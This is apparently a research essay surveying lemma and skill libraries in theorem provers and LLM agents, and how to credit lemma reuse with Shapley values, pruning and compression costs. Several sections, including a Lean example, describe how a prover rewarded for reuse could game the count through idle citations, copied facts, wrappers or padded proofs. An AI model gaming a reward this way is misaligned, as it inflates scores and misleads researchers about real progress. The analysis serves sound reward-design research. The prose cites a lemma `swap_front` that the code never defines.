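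The researchers trained a model from scratch in the same three areas as Minimo (arithmetic, propositional logic and group theory). They report that it generates "a large number" of useful theorems by two measures. The abstract gives no figures, so we can't tell from it how much the usefulness criteria improved on plain Minimo, or how the three areas compare.

Neither measure is strong evidence that the library helps. "Intrinsic usefulness" measures how often the lemmas are used, which is close to what the model was trained for. Successful training would raise this score, but so would learning to pad proofs with citations. "Extrinsic usefulness" comes from a language model's evaluation, which is more independent. But the standard theorems of arithmetic and group theory probably appear many times in that model's training data, so it may rate a famous identity highly whether or not it helps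 this particular prover. A better test would be to count how many held-out theorems a prover proves with and without the lemmas.

### How much does one lemma contribute?

The same test can also score individual lemmas. Let v(S) be the number of target theorems that the prover proves with the library S. The marginal contribution of ℓ is how much worse the prover does when we remove ℓ and leave everything else alone:

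$$m(\ell) = v(L) - v(L \setminus \{\ell\})$$

L1 gets zero by this measure, as it should, and padding a proof with citations doesn't help. But marginal contribution has a serious problem with lemmas that can replace each other. Let A be a + (b + c) = b + (a + c) and let B be (a + b) + c = (a + c) + b, and suppose that either is enough for the same four theorems:

| Lemmas in the library | Theorems proved |
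|---|---|
| Neither | 6 |
| A only | 10 |
| B only | 10 |
| A and B | 10 |

Suppose a prover needs either lemma A or lemma B to prove four theorems. Removing just one of them changes nothing because the other is still there, so each gets a marginal contribution of zero. If a cleanup program then deletes every lemma with a score of zero, it deletes both, and the prover loses the four theorems.

The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, fixes this by averaging over all the orders in which the lemmas could have entered the library. If A comes first, it adds four theorems and B adds none. If B comes first, it is the other way around. Each lemma therefore gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2, and the two scores add up to the four theorems that the pair contributes. For a library of n lemmas, the general formula is

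$$\phi(\ell) = \sum_{S \subseteq L \setminus \{\ell\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{\ell\}) - v(S)\big]$$

This also removes much of the incentive to store copies. With a third interchangeable lemma, each would get 4/3, and the total would still be 4. But the attempt that proposed A loses credit when the prover stores a copy, although A is as good as before. Crediting each lemma only for what it added when it was stored would avoid that, giving A four points and B none if A came first. However, a clumsy early lemma would then keep the credit after the prover finds a better version.

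Shapley values also take a lot of computation. An exact calculation for a library of 20 lemmas needs the prover's results with each of the 1,048,576 possible subsets. Sampling random orders takes less computation, but each order of 1,000 lemmas still needs about 1,000 evaluations. With 100 orders, 200 test theorems per evaluation and one minute per theorem, that comes to 20 million minutes, or about 38 years on one machine.

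Even a plain marginal contribution is hard to measure, because a prover's results vary randomly between runs. If a prover has an even chance of proving each of 200 theorems, the number it proves has a standard deviation of about 7, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 10. A single comparison therefore couldn't detect a lemma that is worth one extra theorem. Reducing the standard error to half a theorem would take about 400 pairs of runs.

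*SkillMentor* (2026), which trains language-model agents rather than theorem provers, uses a measure that is similar to marginal contribution but takes much less computation. When the agent fails a task, a second model, the mentor, proposes new or revised skills, and the agent retries the task with each candidate available. The mentor's reward is 0.3 f + 0.7 Δ, where f appears to score the candidate's format and Δ the improvement. A candidate enters the library only if its format is valid and Δ exceeds 0.5.

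This avoids most of the computation and all of the delay, but it tests the skill on the task that inspired it. In a theorem prover, L4 would pass such a test easily. SkillMentor does check later performance when it cleans up the library, deleting a skill if fewer than 5% of the tasks it was retrieved for succeeded. DreamProver instead deletes rarely used lemmas. SkillMentor's check still doesn't show that the surviving skills helped, because a useless skill survives if the program keeps retrieving it for easy tasks.

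*Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to build skills through a series of edits. Its "rollback reward" assigns credit on an even smaller scale, to individual edits, based on execution.

### An agent trained to reuse its skills

The most detailed evidence on a reuse reward also comes from outside mathematics. In *Reinforcement Learning for Self-Improving Agent with Skill Library*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), a different team from Voyager's, trained an agent for AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as Spotify and Venmo. The agent writes Python functions, runs them and stores the ones that execute without error. Their training method, SAGE, gives the agent two similar tasks in a row and lets it use functions from the first task in the second.

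Each task has an outcome score r between 0 and 1, where 1 means that the agent completed it. The rewards for the first and second tasks are

$$R^1 = r^1 + b \cdot \mathbf{1}[r^1 = 1], \qquad R^2 = r^2 + b$$

where b is 1 if the agent completes the second task using a function from the first, and 0 otherwise. If it completes both tasks without reuse, it gets 1 for each. With reuse, it gets 2 for each. SAGE thus pays both the proposer and the user of a skill, and a single reuse is worth as much as completing a task.

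The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and tested it on 168 tasks, grouped into 56 scenarios of three similar tasks. A scenario counts as completed only if the agent completes all three. The runs with a skill library started from a version of the model that had been trained to imitate demonstrations by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Training | Tasks completed | Scenarios completed | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
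|---|---|---|---|---|
| No library | 69.2% | 51.8% | 16.4 | 3,613 |
| No library, after Claude's demonstrations | 66.1% | 51.2% | 12.8 | 1,284 |
| Library, reward for outcomes only | 69.8% | 55.4% | 13.1 | 1,469 |
| Library, bonus if both tasks succeed | 67.9% | 56.6% | 15.7 | 1,361 |
| Library, reuse bonus (SAGE) | 72.0% | 60.7% | 12.1 | 1,475 |
| SAGE, tested with an empty library | 71.4% | 54.8% | 16.0 | 1,937 |

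Wang and colleagues emphasize that SAGE completes 8.9 percentage points more scenarios than the model in the first row and uses 59% fewer tokens. The token savings seem to come mainly from the demonstrations, since the model in the second row has no library and uses even fewer tokens. Comparing SAGE with the same setup rewarded only for outcomes isolates the reuse bonus, which adds 2.2 points for tasks and 5.3 for scenarios, or about three of the 56 scenarios. The averages come from three test runs of one trained model, so they don't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

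The last row shows what the whole library contributes to the trained agent. Emptying it barely changes the share of completed tasks, but lowers the scenario score by 5.9 points and adds about four steps per task. The library mostly makes the agent faster and more consistent on groups of similar tasks.

The paper reports no test for gaming. With the reuse bonus, the agent stored more functions and used them more often than with the other rewards, but its success rate on tasks where it used them was similar across rewards. The agent also completed more tasks overall, so the extra reuse isn't necessarily gaming, but the skill counts alone would have exaggerated the improvement.

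SAGE also has several safeguards that a plain reuse count lacks. The agent gets no bonus if the second task fails, and calling a function ten times earns no more than calling it once. Under the prompt's instructions, the agent should write general functions with multiple processing steps, avoid functions similar to existing ones, and never call one stored function from another. These rules are meant to discourage trivial skills, duplicates and skills that only serve other skills. A theorem prover couldn't easily adopt the last rule, because much of a library's value comes from lemmas that build on other lemmas.

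Narrow skills can still earn the bonus, because the two training tasks are so similar. In one example, the first task is to message parents and siblings who don't have a Venmo account, and the second is to message siblings and roommates who don't have one. Some tasks in the same scenario even have identical instructions and differ only in the simulated user. When the agent had to find skills in a common library by comparing their descriptions and code with the new task, it completed 56.0% of scenarios instead of 60.7%. With a simple search for similarly worded tasks, it completed 60.1%, but mainly because the search led back to the same scenario.

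Wang and colleagues also tried chains of three tasks, in which a skill could be reused in either of two later tasks. The share of completed scenarios fell to 54.8%. They suspect that the first task received most of the credit for creating skills, and that attempts built such different libraries that comparing their rewards became noisy. Waiting longer to assign credit can therefore make the training signal worse even when it captures more reuse.

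### Rewarding later success instead of use

An alternative is to reward the model for success on later tasks without checking whether it used a particular skill. Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *SkillRise*, have one model solve a series of related tasks and rewrite a short document of advice after each one. The reward for solving task i is simply its outcome r_i. The reward for rewriting the document after task i is

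$$G_i = \sum_{j=i+1}^{K} \gamma^{j-i}\, r_j$$

K is the number of tasks in the series. With three tasks and the paper's discount of 0.6, the first rewrite earns 0.6 r₂ + 0.36 r₃. Mentioning the advice earns nothing by itself, so there is no reason to add needless mentions. However, a bad document also earns credit if the next tasks are easy. Training reduces this problem by comparing eight attempts at the same series, which corrects for the difficulty of the tasks but not for luck.

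On ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the trained model succeeded 85.9% of the time, compared with 83.6% for the best method without such a document. Its success rate rose from 83.6% to 87.5% when the researchers lengthened the test series from two tasks to six, so the document seems to become more useful as it develops. Changing γ from 0.3 to 0.7 made a difference of only about one point in training. This is a weak test of the discount, because a rewrite in a three-task series can influence at most two later tasks. *Skill1* (2026) takes the same general approach and derives all its training signals for selecting, using and writing skills from task outcomes.

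When the same model writes and uses the skills, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from a better library and how much from a better solver. *SkillOS* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by training only the curator, the model that manages the library, and keeping the solver fixed. The curator's reward is mainly the average success rate on all tasks after the first in a group of related ones. Smaller parts reward valid commands, skills that another language model rates highly, and a compact library. The last of these works like a penalty for each item stored.

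On ALFWorld, the solver succeeded in 47.9% of tasks without a library, 53.1% with an untrained curator and 61.2% with a trained one. The last figure is noisy, with a reported spread of 4.6 points. But because the solver's weights don't change, the gain must come from what the library contains and how well the solver can retrieve it. This makes the experiment a better template for testing reuse credit in mathematics than SAGE, whose solver improves along with its library.

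A theorem-proving version would keep the prover fixed, train a separate model to propose lemmas, and reward that model for the target theorems that the prover later proves. A lemma cited only by other lemmas would earn no reward until one of those lemmas helped prove a target theorem. The drawback is that the reward is sparse. If the target theorems are so hard that the prover almost never succeeds, good and bad lemmas will both score zero.

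## Do provers reuse the lemmas they store?

LEGO-Prover has the most closely studied lemma library of any prover, and it almost never reused its lemmas. It collected more than 22,000 of them but was not rewarded for reusing them. Its designers credited the library with helping it solve more problems. Later studies found hardly any lemma that helped with two different problems and attributed most of the improvement to extra computation.

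### How LEGO-Prover builds its library

LEGO-Prover turns proofs written in ordinary English into Isabelle proofs. It runs on ChatGPT (several versions of GPT-3.5), which its designers used without further training. They tested it on miniF2F, a set of 488 high-school competition problems, half for validation and half for testing. Each problem comes with a formal statement and an English proof by a human, which the system can replace with one by GPT-4. An attempt at a problem has four steps:

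1. The decomposer, a prompt to ChatGPT, rewrites the English proof in smaller steps that are closer to Isabelle's. It also suggests statements of lemmas that might help, and the system stores these as requests.
2. A search tool uses the requests and the formal statement to find similar lemmas in the library. It retrieves six for a validation problem and four for a test problem.
3. The formalizer, another prompt, shows ChatGPT the retrieved lemmas and asks for a complete Isabelle file. The file may prove several lemmas before the main theorem, so the model uses a stored lemma by copying it into the file.
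4. Isabelle checks the file. If a step fails, the program tries 11 standard tactics and Sledgehammer, a tool that calls other automated provers. Verified lemmas enter the library, and the statements of failed ones become new requests.

The designers knew that lemmas from this process would mostly fit a single problem. They therefore added the evolver, which runs at the same time and works only on the library. One part of it, the request solver, picks a request that has had few attempts and asks ChatGPT to prove it, with three stored lemmas as references. The other part picks a lemma that it has seldom rewritten and asks for a new version in one of four directions, chosen at random. The examples below show what each direction could do with a² + 9 ≥ 6a, the narrow lemma L3 from the toy library:

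| Direction | Instruction | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Extend dimensions | See if the statement holds in more or fewer dimensions | a² + b² + 18 ≥ 6a + 6b |
| Identify key concepts | Extract the essential idea | (a − 3)² ≥ 0 |
| Parameterize | Replace specific numbers with variables | a² + b² ≥ 2ab |
| Scale complexity | Try simpler and harder versions | a⁴ + 81 ≥ 18a² |

Parameterizing L3 gives L2, the lemma worth keeping, so the evolver could in principle repair a narrow lemma.

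Before storing one of the evolver's lemmas, the program compares its text with the lemmas already in the library and rejects it if the similarity score is above the threshold of 0.85. This catches lemmas with nearly identical text, but it can miss lemmas that state the same fact in different text. *Library Learning Doesn't* describes a later run in which the four lemmas in one prompt contained only two facts. Two of them stated that a² ≥ 0 and the other two that x² + y² ≥ 0, with different names and proofs.

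### The designers' evidence

With human-written English proofs and 100 attempts per problem, LEGO-Prover solved 50.0% of the test problems, compared with 45.5% for the best earlier system. With GPT-4's proofs instead, it solved 45.5%. By the end, the library held 22,532 lemmas. About 11% came from attempts at the problems, 38% from the request solver and 51% from the four directions.

To test the library, the designers removed it along with the evolver and gave each problem 50 attempts. On the validation set, the success rate fell from 50.4% to 47.1%, a difference of about eight problems. The gap widened as the library grew, which is consistent with the lemmas helping. But removing the evolver also removed a large share of the system's calls to ChatGPT, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the lemmas from that of more computation. It also seems to rest on a single run of each version.

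*LEGO-Prover* also reports that 24% (about 32) of the 135 solved validation problems drew on retrieved lemmas. In roughly half of those, the proof copied a lemma directly, and in the rest the model wrote a new lemma modeled on a retrieved one. The paper attributes the low number of direct copies to many miniF2F problems being easy enough to solve without help.

The request solver wrote 71% of the copied lemmas, though it produced only 38% of the library. The four directions, which were supposed to make lemmas more general, produced half of the library but only about 30% of the copied lemmas. So proofs mostly copied lemmas that the system had proved on request, quite possibly for the same problem. Because these figures count uses, we can't tell from them whether any lemma helped with a second problem.

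### Searching for reuse

In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si looked for reused lemmas in the logs that LEGO-Prover's designers had released. The logs cover the final, successful attempt at each solved problem in four experiments (validation and test problems, each with human and GPT-4 proofs). They report that only 1,233 lemmas, about 6% of the library, appeared in the prompts for these attempts. One of them appeared word for word in two solutions. When they searched for names instead of full text, they found six reused lemmas, each reused once.

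The same researchers reran the system with newer models in *LLM Library Learning Fails*. Three runs with GPT-4o-mini on the full test set produced 189 successful attempts, whose prompts contained 583 different lemmas. The model could use what it retrieved, since 13 of the solutions contained a retrieved lemma word for word and 47 contained a lemma's name. But no lemma appeared word for word in two solutions. One lemma's name appeared in two, but this was the case described earlier, in which the lemma didn't make it into the verified proof.

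A larger study added two open models. Berlot-Attwell, Sesterhenn and colleagues (2026), in *Is This LLM Library Learning?*, found slightly more reuse with Llama 3.1, but still very little:

| Runs | Lemmas in prompts | Reused word for word | Reused by name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs (GPT-3.5) | 1,233 | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 583 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 121 | 0 | 0 |
| o3-mini | 75 | 0 | 0 |
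| Qwen3-14B | 83 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 721 | 1 | 3 |

In the reruns, the formalizer's prompt strongly encouraged the models to write reusable lemmas that were nontrivial and as general as possible, but such encouragement evidently doesn't produce many.

### Soft use without soft reuse

Exact searches miss lemmas that the model copies with changes, so the researchers also measured soft use with the token-matching score described earlier. They plotted two curves across levels of similarity. At each level, the first curve shows the share of solved problems whose solution matches at least one retrieved lemma that closely. The second counts a problem only if another problem's solution also matches the same lemma that closely.

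The two curves separate quickly, whereas they would stay fairly close together if the library worked as intended. At a similarity of 0.7, soft reuse is already within one standard deviation of zero, and when it reaches zero, 30% to 40% of the solved problems still show soft use. The original logs show the same pattern. The model adapts lemmas to the problem at hand, but nearly every lemma suits only one problem.

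One lemma from the GPT-4o-mini runs shows why. It reads

$$\prod_{k<n}\left(2^{2^k} + 3^{2^k}\right) = 3^{2^n} - 2^{2^n}$$

The lemma scored 0.96 for soft use on a competition problem about the product (2 + 3)(2² + 3²)(2⁴ + 3⁴)…(2⁶⁴ + 3⁶⁴), which is the case n = 7. It is a sensible step and generalizes the number of factors, but it keeps the bases 2 and 3, so it helps only if another problem has exactly these bases. Replacing them with a and b would give a more useful identity, in which the product times (a − b) equals a^(2ⁿ) − b^(2ⁿ). The parameterizing direction is meant to produce this kind of change.

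### Matching the computation

LEGO-Prover solved more problems than earlier systems, even if it barely reused its lemmas. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si argue that it did so because it used more computation per attempt. Their baseline is Draft-Sketch-Prove, an earlier system without a library that prompts the model to turn the English proof directly into Isabelle and repairs the gaps automatically. The LEGO-Prover paper compared the two systems by number of attempts, but an attempt by LEGO-Prover includes an extra decomposition step, and the evolver keeps calling the model in the background.

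*LLM Library Learning Fails* measures computation by the price of the model calls. It estimates that a LEGO-Prover attempt costs 5.8 times as much as a baseline attempt with GPT-4o-mini, 5.9 times as much with GPT-4o and 14.2 times as much with o3-mini. A difference this large can easily decide a comparison. For example, a prover that has a 2% chance of success per attempt and learns nothing between attempts solves a problem 29% of the time with 17 attempts and 87% of the time with 100.

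The researchers therefore cut LEGO-Prover's attempts until its total cost roughly matched the baseline's. With GPT-4o-mini, this left 17 attempts against 100. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues give these averages over three runs:

| Model | Share of test set | LEGO-Prover, same number of attempts | LEGO-Prover, equal cost | Draft-Sketch-Prove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 25.8% | 17.5% | 35.9% |
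| GPT-4o | 20% | 29.3% | 23.8% | 23.1% |
| o3-mini | 10% | 27.8% | 15.3% | 19.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 10% | 30.6% | 15.3% | 20.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 29.0% | 15.7% | 8.2% |

At the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solves more problems than the baseline with every model except GPT-4o-mini. At equal cost, it keeps a clear lead only with Llama 3.1. With GPT-4o the two systems are about level, and with GPT-4o-mini LEGO-Prover solves about half as many problems as the baseline. The results for o3-mini and Qwen3-14B lean toward the baseline, but they come from only 24 problems, and the gap for o3-mini is a single problem.

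Cutting attempts puts a library at a disadvantage, though, because a library needs time to grow. LEGO-Prover's designers had found only a small advantage early in their runs. So the researchers also gave Draft-Sketch-Prove extra attempts, up to LEGO-Prover's full budget. With most models, Draft-Sketch-Prove stayed ahead of LEGO-Prover or within one standard deviation of it, though the researchers couldn't afford the full extension for o3-mini. With Llama 3.1, the extra attempts closed more than half of the gap, but not all of it.

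Llama 3.1 was therefore the one case where the library might still have made a difference. To test this, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave every problem its own library. The system could still request, prove and rewrite lemmas for a problem, with the same amount of computation, but it couldn't use a lemma from one problem in another. This version solved 30.9% of the test set, compared with 29.0% for the original, a difference within the noise. So reuse across problems doesn't explain LEGO-Prover's improvement with Llama 3.1. The researchers suspect that this model is better at refining an existing proof than at writing one from scratch.

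Making the libraries private is a much cleaner experiment than removing the whole library, because it changes only whether lemmas are shared. *Library Learning Doesn't* ran an earlier version of this experiment with GPT-4o-mini and found that the system with private libraries solved one fewer problem than the original system. That test had only 12 problems, so lemmas had little chance to be reused.

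### Two libraries of Python functions

The same pattern doesn't hold for every system with a library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also studied TroVE and AgentOptimizer, which solve mathematical problems by writing Python programs and store useful functions in a library. Neither produces formal proofs, but like provers that store lemmas, both need a library that helps with later tasks.

TroVE writes 15 programs for each question and takes a majority vote on the answer. Five programs don't use the library, five import something from it, and five create a new function. *Library Learning Doesn't* tested TroVE on 3,201 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and TroVE ended up with 15 functions of its own. Correct solutions reused two of them, a test for perfect squares and a test for primes, three times in total. The researchers then switched off importing but kept the number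 of programs at 15. Accuracy on number theory rose from 25.8% to 29.0%, so the library seems to have wasted attempts the model could have used to solve the problem directly.

TroVE reuses far more functions on TabMWP, a set of word problems about tables. With the model CodeLlama, it reused a function called `total_cost` 2,716 times in a single run. Most of the popular functions do something simple, such as adding up a column or finding a median. Some are wrong. One meant to recognize cubes checks whether x³ = x, which is true only for −1, 0 and 1. Despite this reuse, TroVE solved only 40.1% of the TabMWP problems, while prompting CodeLlama directly with the same number of programs per question solved 45.4%.

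TroVE still led in a few areas. In precalculus, it scored 20.4% with CodeLlama, compared with 15.4% for direct prompting with equal computation. But it learned only one precalculus function across the runs the researchers checked, so reusing its own functions can hardly explain the difference. TroVE also stores import statements for standard Python packages, and these may have helped.

AgentOptimizer has the better library. It writes and revises functions on training problems, which the model can then call on test problems. One function computes the volume and surface area of a cone, and GPT-4o used functions like this in correct solutions to geometry problems. Yet GPT-4o solved 64.2% of those problems with the library and 66.3% with just a Python interpreter, at about one-ninth of the cost. GPT-4o-mini solved 60.0% either way. A system can therefore reuse its library without solving more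 problems, so rewarding reuse for its own sake may not improve results.

### Did the lemmas help as examples?

LEGO-Prover argues that many lemmas can't be reused directly but are very helpful as reference examples, and it never claims that direct copying is the library's main benefit. In one case, the system retrieved a lemma about the product of 4k for k from 1 to n. The model then wrote a different lemma, that the product of (ak + a)/(ak) is n + 1, and proved it by induction in a similar way. A search for matching tokens could easily miss this kind of help.

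Berlot-Attwell and colleagues looked for reuse with embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They measured how similar each lemma was to the proofs it was retrieved for, then compared the two highest scores. A reused lemma should be close to both proofs, but the second score was sharply lower. This is weaker evidence against reuse than it sounds, because some drop is inevitable when the scores are ranked.

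The private libraries are better evidence against the designers' defense, since they block every way a lemma from one problem could help with another, including imitation and reuse inside the evolver. But the only full-sized test of this kind used Llama 3.1. Nobody has published such a test for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original results, so the lemmas may have served as useful examples for that model.

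The reruns have other weaknesses. With GPT-4o-mini, LEGO-Prover solved only about half as many test problems as its designers had reported with GPT-3.5, while Draft-Sketch-Prove came close to its published score. The researchers reworded the prompts and found no sign that the prompts were to blame, but something may still have put LEGO-Prover at a disadvantage. The prompts were also a poor fit for o3-mini, a reasoning model that sometimes put its proofs in the wrong format. These problems affect the success rates more than the reuse counts. The original logs, which don't depend on the reruns, show just as little direct reuse.

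It's also possible that miniF2F offers few chances for reuse. Competition problems are deliberately varied, and Isabelle's standard library already contains many of the facts they share. *Library Learning Doesn't* suggests the same may be true of MATH and leaves open whether the two systems could build a reusable library from more suitable problems.

### A library without reuse credit

LEGO-Prover doesn't show what happens when a prover is rewarded for reusing lemmas, because nothing in it favored lemmas that proofs had already used. The model's weights stayed fixed, so a successful lemma didn't make similar ones more likely. A verified lemma entered the library if it differed enough from the existing ones. The search tool ranked lemmas by similarity to the query, not by past use in proofs. The evolver favored the lemmas it had rewritten least, which spread its effort evenly across the library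 instead of concentrating it on useful lemmas.

This baseline result shows that, without reuse credit, a prover that stores nearly everything it proves can end up with thousands of lemmas it never retrieves and a few hundred it uses once. Reuse credit could improve on this by changing which lemmas the prover writes or keeps, and DreamProver, which deletes rarely used lemmas, reports more reuse. But if the training problems share few useful lemmas, the prover will rarely receive a reuse reward, or the reward will encourage it to cite lemmas it doesn't need.

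Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suggest training models with reinforcement learning to build libraries, possibly with a reward for compression. They also propose generating a set of problems from a known library, so that researchers could tell whether a prover had missed reusable lemmas or had none to find.

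## Does credit for reuse favour trivial lemmas?

A reward for reuse would encourage a prover like LEGO-Prover to write lemmas that apply to more than one problem. But trivial lemmas like n + 0 = n are the easiest to use in many proofs. If the reward simply counts citations, citing a trivial lemma earns as much credit as citing one that replaces a page of argument. Trivial lemmas are also far easier to prove, so the prover earns more credit for less effort by writing them.

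Citation counts can still be useful. *Automated Lemma Discovery in Agentic Program Verification* (2026) describes LemmaNet, which verifies programs by proving formulas called verification conditions. The researchers had no human-written lemmas to compare with, so they judged LemmaNet's lemmas by counting the successful proofs that used them. Of the 78 conditions that only LemmaNet proved, 69 have proofs that need at least one of its lemmas. This is fairly good evidence that the lemmas helped. But the researchers used the count to evaluate lemmas after LemmaNet had produced them. Even if the count tracks quality in that setting, it may stop doing so once a prover is trained to increase it.

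### Three ways to raise the count

A prover can collect more citations without proving anything more by copying a known fact, by wrapping a lemma in further lemmas, or by citing a lemma that a proof doesn't need. This Lean code does all three:

```lean
theorem swap_copy (a b c : Nat) : a + (b + c) = b + (a + c) :=
  Nat.add_left_comm a b c      -- a copy of a standard fact

theorem swap_wrap (a b c : Nat) : a + (b + c) = b + (a + c) :=
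  swap_copy a b c              -- a wrapper around the copy

theorem target_three (x y : Nat) : x + (y + 1) = y + (x + 1) := by
  have h := swap_copy 1 2 3    -- an idle citation
  exact swap_wrap x y 1
```

`Nat.add_left_comm` is part of Lean's standard library and states the same thing as `swap_front`, so `swap_front` was itself a copy all along.

Whether wrappers raise the reward depends on the counting rule. Suppose that three target theorems use L2, the inequality a² + b² ≥ 2ab from the toy library, through two wrappers. L2 then has one use (in the first wrapper), the first wrapper has one use (in the second), and the second wrapper has three. The total number of uses rises from three to five, but the number of reuses stays at two, because each new wrapper adds one citation and also one lemma whose first use doesn't count. But if the designer rewards every use, or gives full credit for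 indirect uses, adding wrappers raises the reward. With recursive uses, all three lemmas score 3.

Under a plain reuse count, the prover scores higher if it splits L2's proof in half, stores each half as a lemma and cites both in each target proof. That gives six uses and four reuses.

So far, the claim that a prover would learn to produce copies or wrappers to collect credit rests only on what the scoring rule rewards. Researchers have observed that a proof can cite a lemma it doesn't need and still be valid (discussed below), and duplicate lemmas appear in both human-written libraries and LEGO-Prover's. But nobody was rewarding reuse in those cases.

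No published experiment seems to have trained the same prover with and without a reuse reward to check whether its library inflates. The closest work on rewards is SAGE, the app-using agent from Wang and colleagues. An unnecessary call to a stored function would seem to qualify for its bonus, but the paper doesn't test this. *ProofEvolve* (2026) reports a well-controlled test of the library, using synthetic theorems in which later ones build on lemmas from earlier ones. The prover solved 19.8% of them when its library grew from one theorem to the next and 7.3% when the researchers emptied the library before each theorem, with everything else unchanged. An inflation experiment would need the same kind of control, but would vary the reward instead of the library.

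### Pruning proofs before counting

Idle citations are the easiest of these tricks to deal with, because a program can delete a citation and check whether the proof still works. Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation* to clean their training data. They trained a prover for HOL Light without human proofs. At each step, the prover chooses a tactic and a list of earlier theorems, or premises, for the tactic to use. It has about 10,000 premises to choose from, and at first it can't tell which are relevant, so the researchers extended its list with premises that shared symbols with the goal.

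This only works if irrelevant premises do little harm. To test that, Bansal and colleagues took successful steps from human proofs, 250 for each of two common tactics, and added random premises:

| Random premises added | MESON still succeeds | REWRITE gives the same result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 4 | 97.0% | 95.4% |
| 8 | 87.3% | 93.0% |
| 16 | 53.0% | 85.8% |
| 32 | 6.0% | 73.1% |

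MESON searches for a proof in first-order logic, and REWRITE replaces terms using equations. A proof step that cites eight irrelevant premises usually still works, and a raw citation count would credit all eight.

Before training on a proof, the program therefore reruns each step without its last premise. If the result is the same, it drops that premise for good, then tries the one before it, and so on. The dropped premises become negative examples, so the model learns to rank them lower.

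The trained prover proved 56.3% of the validation theorems with the added premises and 7.0% without them. The best model trained only on human proofs proved 49.95%. Bansal and colleagues credit much of the method's efficiency to the combination of adding and pruning premises. They didn't run a version without pruning, so we can't tell how much pruning contributed.

A designer could prune proofs in the same way before counting reuses. In `target_three`, the program would delete the line with the idle citation, and `swap_copy` would lose that use. But there are several things pruning can't do:

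- It can't tell a copy from the original. If a step lists `Nat.add_left_comm` and then its copy, the program tries the copy first and drops it. If the order is reversed, it drops the original, and the copy gets the credit.
- It can't catch a detour. A prover could rewrite a goal with a lemma in one step and rewrite it back in the next. Removing the lemma from either step changes that step's result, so the program keeps both citations.
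- It leaves wrappers untouched. `target_three` gets its result from `swap_wrap`, and the proof of `swap_wrap` needs `swap_copy`. If the program deletes either citation, a proof fails.

The halves of L2 survive for the same reason as the wrappers. Each proof, as written, depends on the lemmas it cites, even though the library would be better with fewer lemmas.

### Charging for each lemma

To discourage wrappers and copies, the designer can penalise each stored lemma, usually by the length of its statement and proof. A lemma is then worth storing only if it saves more text than it adds.

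Suppose that a lemma's proof takes c lines, its statement takes one line, and k proofs cite it in one line each. Without the lemma, each of the k proofs has to include the whole argument, for a total of kc lines. With the lemma, the total is c + 1 lines for the lemma itself and k lines for the citations. The saving is

$$kc - (c + 1 + k) = (k-1)c - k - 1$$

The same formula can be written as

$$(k-1)(c-1) - 2$$

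Here k − 1 is the number of reuses, c − 1 is the number of lines each reuse saves, and 2 is the fixed overhead of one line for the statement and one for the first citation.

In the toy library, L1 is a copy of a standard fact, so its proof takes one line. Four proofs cite it, so its saving is 3 · 0 − 2 = −2. If L2's proof takes six lines, its three uses give a saving of 2 · 5 − 2 = 8. L3 and L4 are each used once, so their saving is −2 however long their proofs are. Only L2 then has a positive saving, though the raw count ranked it below L1.

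A lemma with a one-line proof always scores −2, however often it is cited. A lemma used twice saves text only if its proof is at least four lines long, while three lines are enough for a lemma used three times.

The table below applies each trick to the toy library. The last column compares the total length of the text with and without the lemmas:

| Lemmas | Uses | Reuses | Reuses after pruning | Lines saved |
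|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 alone | 3 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| L2, with idle citations in two more proofs | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| L2 behind two wrappers | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| L2 split into two three-line lemmas | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| L1, the copy | 4 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

None of the tricks beats an honest L2 in the last column.

The main reason to penalise a prover for storing a lemma is that the lemma adds an option to consider at every step. The disk space it takes up matters less. Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, an essay on how AI might discover mathematics on its own, estimate the time to find a proof as roughly b^D, where b is the number of options per step and D is the number of steps. With 10 options and six steps, there are a million combinations. Adding a lemma that doesn't shorten the proof raises this to about 1.77 million. If the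 lemma saves one step, the number falls to about 161,000. Real provers don't try every combination, but they face a similar tradeoff.

But an entry cost creates another loophole. If the program takes c from the prover's own proof of the lemma, the prover can earn more credit by making that proof longer. Padding L1's proof from one line to six would raise its calculated saving from −2 to 13, above L2's 8. The designer would have to use the shortest proof that anyone can find, and a prover rewarded for longer proofs won't help look for it. The formula also assumes that every citation replaces c lines, so the program still needs to prune the proofs first.

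### Compression in DreamCoder, Stitch and Peano

Researchers in program synthesis, where a system writes programs to fit given examples, already use a more general version of this calculation. One such system, DreamCoder, solves tasks like finding the function that turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 4, 6. Barkeshli and colleagues describe how it then finds code that its solutions share and turns it into new functions, which shorten the existing solutions and can be used in later tasks.

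Stitch, a method for finding such functions, gives each candidate A the score

$$U(A) = \text{cost}(P) - \text{cost}(A) - \text{cost}(\text{Rewrite}(P, A))$$

Here P is the collection of existing programs, and Rewrite(P, A) is the same collection after Stitch replaces the shared code with calls to A. If the cost is the number of lines, the three terms for a lemma are kc, c + 1 and k, which gives the saving formula above. Stitch calls A only where the call replaces something, so this score never counts idle citations.

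Scoring by compression can still favour small abstractions, because they are easier to find. Barkeshli and colleagues speculate that search time grows exponentially with the size of the abstraction. If so, a program with limited time will find many small savings before it finds a large one.

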